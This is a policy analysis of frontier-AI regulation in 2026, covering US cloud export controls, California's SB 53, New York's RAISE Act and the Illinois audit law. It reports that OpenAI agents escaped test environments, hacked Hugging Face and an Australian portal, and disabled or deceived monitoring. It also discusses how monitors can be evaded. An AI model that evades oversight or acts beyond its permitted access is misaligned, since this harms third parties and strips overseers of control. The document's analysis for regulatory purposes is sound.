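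An operator cannot escape the limit by dividing a customer's work among several of its sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the text does not settle whether an operator must add up the access it gives separate restricted companies. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, the operator is above the limit when it counts them together and far below it when it counts them separately.

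A restricted company might also rent a little under the limit from each of several unconnected operators. That would probably not help it train one large model, because the sites would have to work together closely and might then count as linked. But it could help the company run finished models, since separate copies can answer separate questions.

### The 90-day period and the exclusions

Data centres that gave restricted companies a "significant" amount of computing power before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, so a data centre could apply promptly and still miss the deadline because the bureau was slow. The provision doesn't define "significant", though the bureau seems to mean the same 12 million TPP.

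The exclusion for recommendation systems is narrow. An online shop that uses the same chips to write its product descriptions would not qualify, because its system generates new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to the bureau.

American cloud companies are not exempt, so a data centre that Microsoft owns in Norway faces the same limit as a Norwegian-owned one. But the National Law Review notes that section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Shanghai company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this control. The customer-identification rule of 2024 would at least have required the cloud company to identify the customer.

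The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because the government thinks smugglers are likely to divert them. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the supplier reports each month who received the chips, how many they received and where the chips went. These reports will give the government part of the register of advanced chips that researchers had proposed for finding undeclared clusters.

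The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on the export of model weights.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

The bureau calculates the total processing performance of a chip as

TPP = 2 × M × L

where M is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, and L is the bit length of the numbers. Each multiply-accumulate combines one multiplication with one addition, so doubling M gives the ordinary count of operations per second. For the H100 that count is about 989.5 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and the TPP is

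989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but the bit length L is half as large, so the TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from appearing more powerful merely because it uses less precise numbers.

The number of H100s at the limit is then

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

so the 758th chip exceeds it. The figure of 750 that TechCrunch calculated was close enough. Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, according to the National Law Review.

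| Chip or rack | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

SB 1047 defined a computing cluster by its operations per second, while the federal limit is set in TPP, which also depends on bit length, so comparing the two requires choosing a bit length. With 16-bit numbers, the federal limit of 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, and SB 1047's figure of 10^20 is about 133 times as high. With 8-bit numbers, the federal limit equals 1.5 × 10^18, and SB 1047's figure is about 67 times as high. SB 1047 also counted the capacity of the whole cluster, whereas the federal rule counts only what restricted companies can use.

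A restricted company that stays just below the limit can still do a good deal. On the European Commission's assumption that chips reach half their peak speed, 90 days of training would come to

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.5 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 3% of California's threshold and less than a third of the EU's. The company could instead run a trained model of Alder's size and generate more than 300,000 answers a day, each with 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The limit makes it hard to train a frontier model or serve one to millions of people, but it can't stop a small team from using one.

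### Whether the bureau has the authority

WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule. The bureau had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. Its support for the bill suggests that it may not already have had that authority.

The bureau's best answer is that the rule regulates chips, not the rental service. Export controls have long depended on how the buyer will use an item, and a condition on selling chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese customers fits that practice well. The bureau also treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer" within the foreign country, which would cover a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer.

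This reasoning is weakest for a data centre that was already serving the same Chinese customer before 19 November. Nobody has shipped a chip or changed its use, so there is no obvious transfer to license. WilmerHale makes the related point that the rule does not identify the prohibition these 90-day licences would give relief from. An operator that refuses to apply may have a good argument that it has broken no law, but it would risk losing its future supply of American chips.

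The bureau has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Many companies thought this applied to chips that a Chinese company bought or received. In the preamble to the new rule, the bureau maintains that the phrase always covered chips for a data centre outside China if a restricted company remotely used more than half of the centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves.

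Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable", and the bureau's own guidance from May 2025 supports that doubt. It described training models for Chinese companies only as a warning sign, which the bureau would have had little reason to do if the older rule had plainly covered these data centres. The guidance did cover more cases, because it had no 50 percent test, but a company reading it at the time could reasonably have concluded that renting chips to a Chinese customer did not itself require a licence.

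### What the rule shows about checking customers

The federal government has now adopted a form of the know-your-customer duty that researchers proposed in 2023. The federal threshold is far lower than the proposed one, and the questions also cover the customer's own customers. If data centres can check everyone who rents the equivalent of 758 H100s, they can also check the far fewer customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. This weakens any argument that the checks required by SB 1047's cluster duties are impossible.

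By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for only about two weeks, so there was no record of how well companies complied or how many restricted customers they found. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects practical problems. Operators need a reliable way to measure TPP across all their customers, and existing contracts may not entitle them to ask who those customers serve. A restricted company can also use a front company whose papers look in order. The duty to ask about control as well as ownership helps only if someone answers truthfully or the operator investigates.

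The federal government's control over chip supply makes these checks easier to impose. A Norwegian data centre has a strong reason to answer an American supplier's questions because it will want more chips next year. California has no such power over foreign data centres, so it had to rely on fines in SB 1047.

Data centre operators can also check who owns a customer more easily than what the customer intends. They can compare the customer's account of its owners with company registers and ask for documents. SB 1047 would have required operators to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. No register records that, so they would have had to rely on the customer's word and its pattern of use. If the federal rule worked, it would be good evidence that cloud companies can identify large customers, but weaker evidence that they can find out what those customers are building.

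The rule would provide almost no evidence about model safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it by citing the danger that rivals will use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, harms that California's laws also address. But the rule's requirements depend on where a customer is headquartered, regardless of how carefully the customer tests its models.

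The bureau could perhaps use licences to improve safety, since it can attach conditions to them, as it did with customer screening in January 2026. It could require a restricted company to test its models or protect its weights in return for computing power. But this would not cover American developers that train in the United States, because they need no export licence and the rule does not apply to the data centres they use.

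## What disclosure has revealed since January 2026

The federal cloud rule is too new to have produced results, but SB 53 had been in force for eleven months by early December 2026. In that time, developers published fuller accounts of how they manage catastrophic risk, OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, and California sued the company. The public record does not show that SB 53 helped the state learn of these failures, partly because developers' reports to the state are confidential.

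### How open developers were before the law

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the best picture of what companies disclosed before SB 53 took effect. It is the third edition of the index that Bommasani helped compile. A company's score is the number of indicators it meets out of 100, each of which is a specific piece of information it must disclose adequately. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release.

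The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers used AI agents to search for public information and then checked each result by hand.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta 29, but Anthropic lost only 5 and Google 6.

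The fall probably overstates how much companies changed. The researchers replaced many of the indicators and added DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, none of which scored well. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered their scores. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, but in 2025 it published no figure.

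Companies disclosed less about training computation than about most other subjects, so outsiders still have to estimate which models exceed SB 53's threshold. Shortly after Newsom signed the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models had crossed it, including some from OpenAI and xAI.

The index cannot show whether SB 53 works, because the researchers finished scoring before October 2025. Many of the index's indicators also concern topics SB 53 does not cover, such as training data and energy use, so a developer could comply fully with the law and still score badly.

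### The frameworks that developers published

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. These gaps make SB 53 harder to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

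SB 53 is probably part of the reason for the new documents. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic added a separate compliance framework to its existing safety policy. The framework's commitment to explain material changes within 30 days closely follows the wording of the statute. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. But the EU's rules were pushing the same companies in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the California law.

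The OpenAI framework led to the first prominent public dispute over whether a developer had kept its promises. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune. OpenAI had committed to assessing every new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign each risk a level from one to three, which would determine the safeguards. The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

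OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it regards as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It says the May document explains how its practices meet regulatory requirements. Under the older framework, it rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level.

OpenAI may have assigned the missing levels without publishing them, so their absence does not prove a violation. The question would then be whether its system cards summarised the assessments well enough. If OpenAI never assigned the levels, it appears to have broken its own framework, unless ratings under the older Preparedness Framework count instead. This defence is weakest for loss of control, because the Midas Project maintains that the older framework does not assess that risk separately. GPT-5.6 was one of the models that escaped OpenAI's control in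 July.

The Attorney General could probably resolve the dispute by obtaining the assessments. If a court found a violation for each of the three releases, the fines would total at most $3 million. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of any fine under SB 53.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI's framework was specific, which gives other developers one more reason to promise less.

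### Changes that developers did not announce

A developer can also weaken a promise before anyone tests it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how clearly developers announce such changes. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, looking for material changes such as a different threshold, a narrower scope or a weaker obligation. For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn of it.

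If M is the number of material changes, S the number that the account omits and P the number that it mentions only vaguely, then

strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M

lenient silent revision rate = S / M

The strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. Out of 100 material changes, a reader would learn clearly about 36, vaguely about 34 and not at all about 30. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to disclose clearly 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

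This is compatible with the finding that frameworks have become fuller. Alder could add ten pages on cybersecurity to its framework and change "will test" to "may test" in the same revision.

Zhu's figures should be treated with some caution. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and Anthropic's own policies were among the documents. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded the entries independently. When the model repeated the task three times, the runs agreed closely on which changes were material (0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less on whether a developer had announced a change, which is harder to judge (0.76 to 0.80). Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, which makes the overall direction look worse.

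The documents go back well before January 2026, so the study does not measure compliance with SB 53. It does reveal a gap in the law, which requires a developer to publish a changed framework and a justification but allows the justification to explain the revision in general terms, without identifying each changed commitment. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list the changes.

A marked-up copy showing every edit would be even more complete and would take developers almost no effort. Anthropic has published one with each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. It also publishes a list of changes to its separate compliance framework, but readers cannot check that list because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. It broke the law if it made a material revision after 1 January 2026 without giving a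 justification and SB 53's main duties covered it at the time.

### What only the state can see

The public cannot tell how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to the Office of Emergency Services, because individual reports are confidential and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. A low number in that summary could mean that few incidents occurred, that the definition excluded most incidents, or that developers failed to report them.

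The summaries of risk from internal use are also confidential. Much of the danger in 2026 arose inside companies, where models wrote code, ran experiments and took part in tests before release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that SB 53 does not specify what the summaries must say about internal use. Alder could perhaps comply by writing that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable.

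Charnock and colleagues propose that developers answer questions about four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** How do the internal models perform on tests of AI research and programming, and how do they differ from models on sale?
- **Use:** What work do the models do, and do they run for minutes or for days without a person directing them? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
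- **Safeguards:** How does the company monitor the models, and has it tested whether they can fool the monitoring?
- **Governance:** Which uses does the company prohibit, who has access, and what happens when a model behaves in a worrying way?

An official could learn from the answers whether Alder's model had spent three days changing the company's training software without human review. But if Alder published everything, competitors might learn about its research, and attackers (or the model itself) might learn how to evade the company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing brief summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This seems sensible, and California already has a confidential channel it could use.

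Even full answers would reveal only what a developer knows. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could not have listed in a summary beforehand.

### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case for testing a disclosure law. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

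Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report and other accounts. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 21 July. European officials have said that OpenAI told the Commission before the announcement.

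OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but it found out four days after the victim had made the attack public. No reporting deadline could have shortened that delay.

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published reports on the attack in late August. OpenAI also said it had commissioned an independent report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Outsiders have examined this incident more closely than most, but they depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence.

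Much less is known about an earlier incident. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). IBTimes UK adds that OpenAI models reached non-public data on Australian government websites. OpenAI reportedly told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Neither article states when OpenAI discovered the access, so it is unclear whether the company noticed it late or delayed reporting it. Neither article mentions an independent check of what happened.

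OpenAI has told California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and nobody has confirmed that they were 80 separate cyberattacks.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises. The table compares them with what is publicly known about the two cases, assuming that the models exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

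| Kind of incident | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights that causes death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion of damage | No harm on that scale known | No harm on that scale known |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Control lost, but no injury known | Control apparently lost, but no injury known |
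| Deception that undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly | Too little information |

OpenAI thus had no clear duty to report the Hugging Face attack, even though hundreds of agents had broken into another company. The only serious argument for a duty is based on deception. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has itself described agents that worked around technical controls and cooperated through unapproved channels.

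SB 53 requires developers to report deception only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it. That exception probably would not protect OpenAI, because a test of hacking is not a test of deception. The attack also seems to be good evidence of increased catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines to include very destructive cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. If the agents deceived OpenAI's monitoring during the attack, a report was probably due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI identified its agents, but probably no report was due if they escaped only because the environment was insecure. OpenAI's public announcement came two weeks before 4 August.

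A later disclosure fits the definition better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. If they did so by deception during ordinary work, the main remaining question is whether their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have made that judgement first, and any report it sent to the state would be confidential.

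On the known facts, SB 53 probably did not require a report in the Australian case. Stolen health records can do real damage, but the law does not count a privacy breach as a critical safety incident.

SB 53 was supposed to help the state learn about dangers early, and an escape that injures nobody gives that kind of warning. The narrow definition excludes such an escape, which might have been reasonable if lawmakers had wanted to hear only about disasters. Many of the 80 incidents may also fall outside the definition because they injured nobody. The California working group had expected the state to expand its list of reportable harms with experience, and the events of summer 2026 are a strong reason to add losses of control that cause no injury.

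### California's investigation and lawsuit

California obtained its most striking figure, the 80 losses of control, during an investigation by Attorney General Bonta. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Bonta had opened a formal investigation by September. At the end of that month he served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

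Bonta sued on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI had answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow that it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. It also objects that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

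IBTimes UK lists two legal claims, one for public nuisance and one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It mentions no separate claim under SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could perhaps count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state's main argument concerns unsafe testing and misleading assurances about that testing.

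The older laws have advantages over SB 53 for the state. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can argue that OpenAI misled the public about ordinary hacking, without having to connect its statements to catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. SB 53 lets him seek only fines, whereas in this case he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works.

Those changes matter more than the fines, which are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

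80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would also force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Less than a year after its disclosure law took effect, California was effectively asking a court to impose on one company the kind of development rules it had declined to impose on the whole industry.

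The suit also shows how disclosure can support enforcement. Bonta uses OpenAI's reports against it, including the October report on disabled monitoring and a November research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Defenders of SB 53 expected published information to help courts and regulators in this way. But a developer that sees a rival's candid reports quoted in a lawsuit may publish less, and SB 53 does not clearly require reports of this kind.

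The case could reveal more than SB 53 has, because each side must give the other evidence during discovery. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who examined Los Angeles's restaurant grades, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial would make that less likely.

### What containment rules and customer checks would have added

Checks on cloud customers would have revealed almost nothing, because everyone already knew who OpenAI was and that it trained frontier models using enormous amounts of computing power. A cloud company might have noticed unexpected traffic leaving the test environment, but neither SB 1047 nor the federal rule of 2026 would have required it to look.

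SB 1047's duties on developers would have helped more, though less than its supporters might hope. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours, because the bill required reports when a model acted on its own initiative and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. But the bill's limits on using dangerous models internally exempted evaluation, and the agents escaped during one. Its duty of reasonable care concerned critical harms, so OpenAI could have argued that an attack on one company, with damage far below that level, did not show a breach.

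A rule written for dangerous tests would have applied more clearly. It could require a developer to isolate the test from the internet, monitor it continuously and stop it when an agent reaches an outside system. According to Johnson, METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. A rule could require stronger barriers.

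Whether such a rule would have prevented the attack is less certain. OpenAI had intended the environment to be isolated, so it might have believed it was complying. The rule would have worked much better if an independent team had first tried to break out of the environment, as Rein did with Anthropic's monitoring. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. If that is true, a competent inspector could have found the flaw, which would have remained under a law that requires only a description of the environment.

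Bonta can already argue under general law that OpenAI was careless, but only after an incident, and a court will take months or years to decide. A containment rule would have given OpenAI a definite standard beforehand. It would also have needed regular updates as models became able to get past old barriers, which was one of the original arguments for choosing disclosure.

### The Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53

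The most detailed guide to implementing SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November 2026. Scott Singer, who helped lead the California Report, led the writing, with twelve co-authors including Marta Ziosi. They call the law "a critical first step" and argue that it eases the evidence dilemma by producing information for later policies. They conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that can fully automate AI research.

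The second recommendation fits the events of 2026 especially well, because the incident definition covers so little of the Hugging Face attack. Singer and colleagues also identify choices the state must make early, including which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and how to decide which incident reports need urgent attention. They expect these choices to influence how California manages AI risk for years.

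Their account of verification is more generous than the first year justifies. They write that the approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned a year earlier that the law itself provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far that prediction looks right, since a nonprofit found the missing risk levels and Bonta relied on subpoenas to investigate the escapes. (Newsom has since signed two laws on independent AI audits, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.)

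Some contributors to the study have since moved to organisations that SB 53 directly affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, who was in the study's advisory group but was not an author, is now at OpenAI. The study discloses these moves and notes that all three contributed before moving. There is no sign that the new jobs influenced its conclusions, and Chen's knowledge should help the Office with a difficult new task. But the moves show that few people have this expertise and that developers are competing with the state to hire them.

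## Audits, federal bills and the dispute over state law, 2025 to 2026

When California's legislature dropped yearly audits from SB 53 in September 2025, no American state required an outsider to check a frontier developer's safety reports. Illinois enacted such a requirement in July 2026, and two months later California passed laws to regulate the auditors. New York's legislature had gone further in 2025 by passing a ban on dangerous releases, but the governor negotiated its removal. Federal politicians were still arguing over whether states should make these laws.

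### New York's bar on dangerous releases

In June 2025, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. The bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included using the model inside the company for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

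Developers also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, publish a redacted safety protocol and keep test records that others could use to repeat the tests. The bill did not impose a shutdown duty or any duties on cloud companies. Earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but neither was in the June text.

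The bill included a clause on distillation, which SB 1047 and SB 53 do not mention. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model if its computation cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour and on the European Commission's assumptions about chips, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student model that a competitor distilled from Alder's took about half of that, including the computation for generating the answers, so the clause would not have covered it. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The clause would therefore have covered some of Alder's smaller models, but not those of a small company that copied Alder's abilities cheaply.

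Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memo, she objected that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had proposed a complete rewrite, which legislators at first refused. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that they strengthened her version somewhat before she signed. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

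The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with one very close to SB 53. The table compares both versions with the Illinois law.

| | RAISE bill, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 | Illinois SB 315, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
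| Release | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed once the report is public | Allowed once the report is public |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger |
| Loss of control without injury | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Usually not reportable | Usually not reportable |
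| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul had a point, because "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little idea of what it may release. But that vagueness did not necessarily justify removing the ban. The legislature could have kept it and let the Department of Financial Services define the term, since the amended law allows the department to make detailed rules. Without the ban, the department probably cannot prohibit a release on safety grounds.

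The law still differs from California's in a few ways, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, receives the reports. Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their owners, offices and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence but works as a register, because the statement contains nothing about a model's safety.

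Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential safety reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The amended law already lets the new office pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. Under this plan, a state with no frontier AI law could learn about a danger that a developer had reported only to New York.

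### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House had passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously, according to Mondaq. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on the same template, after California's and New York's. Its main addition is the audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as part of a wider move from transparency to independent verification.

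The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days. For Alder, the audit would work like this:

1. Alder chooses and pays an outside auditor. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, which includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and Alder may not make the fee depend on the result.
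2. Alder gives the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect secrets, Alder may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies.
3. The auditor reports whether Alder has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and Alder's reasons for them, and assesses Alder's internal controls.
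4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Alder publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General.

If either office asks to see the report, Alder may still redact trade secrets and security details, so the auditor could know considerably more about a problem than the officials who have to act on it. However, another section refers to unredacted copies in the state's possession, so lawmakers may have expected officials to obtain them in some other way.

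The audit covers only the section of the law that requires developers to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, send the state summaries of internal risk and avoid false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. An auditor would check whether Alder followed its own procedures for handling incidents, but the law does not require the auditor to check whether Alder reported each one to the state. This gap is unfortunate because the events of summer 2026 raised doubts about that kind of reporting.

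Alder would violate the law by failing to have an audit, but not merely by receiving a bad report. After a bad report, the Attorney General would still have to prove that Alder broke a duty, such as the duty to follow its framework, though the report would provide much of the evidence. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million, or about 33 hours of Alder's revenue, for a later one. The law therefore relies heavily on Alder's fear of a bad published report.

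The first useful reports may not appear until 2029. The duty under Illinois law to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts work that month will have little conduct to check.

### What an audit can establish

Suppose Alder's framework promises that testers will try 300 times to make each new model help with a nerve agent, and that Alder will release the model only if it refuses every time. An audit could examine whether Alder kept this promise, whether the promise is a good one, or whether the model is safe. The Illinois audit is designed to establish only whether Alder kept the promise. Mondaq describes the auditors as examining "model risks and mitigations", but under the statute they assess compliance.

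These conclusions can come apart even when everyone is honest. If the model gives in on a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses all 300 times is

(1 − p)^300

If p is 0.5 percent, this chance is about 22 percent. The model could easily pass, and the auditor would correctly report that Alder had kept its promise. But a terrorist who then made 500 similar attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

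1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92

If a model resists all 300 attacks in a test, testers can be 95 percent confident only that similar attacks would succeed less than about 1 percent of the time. A cleverer attacker may do better, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

A compliance audit is still worth having because it could reveal that Alder had run 30 attempts instead of 300, which nobody outside the company could otherwise find out. An auditor could also help settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's missing risk levels by checking whether the company had assigned any.

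But audits give Alder another reason to make vague promises, because these leave an auditor with little to report. Illinois requires auditors to recommend ways to improve compliance, but it does not expressly require them to assess whether the promises are clear enough to check, as California's abandoned audit would have, or whether they are strict enough. To close this gap, a legislature could set minimum standards or have auditors judge whether a framework is adequate. The second option would give private firms considerable power to decide how much risk is acceptable.

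### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to Ramos, the governor's office called them the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. MLex (2026) links them to the summer's incidents, after which policymakers were less willing to let companies evaluate themselves.

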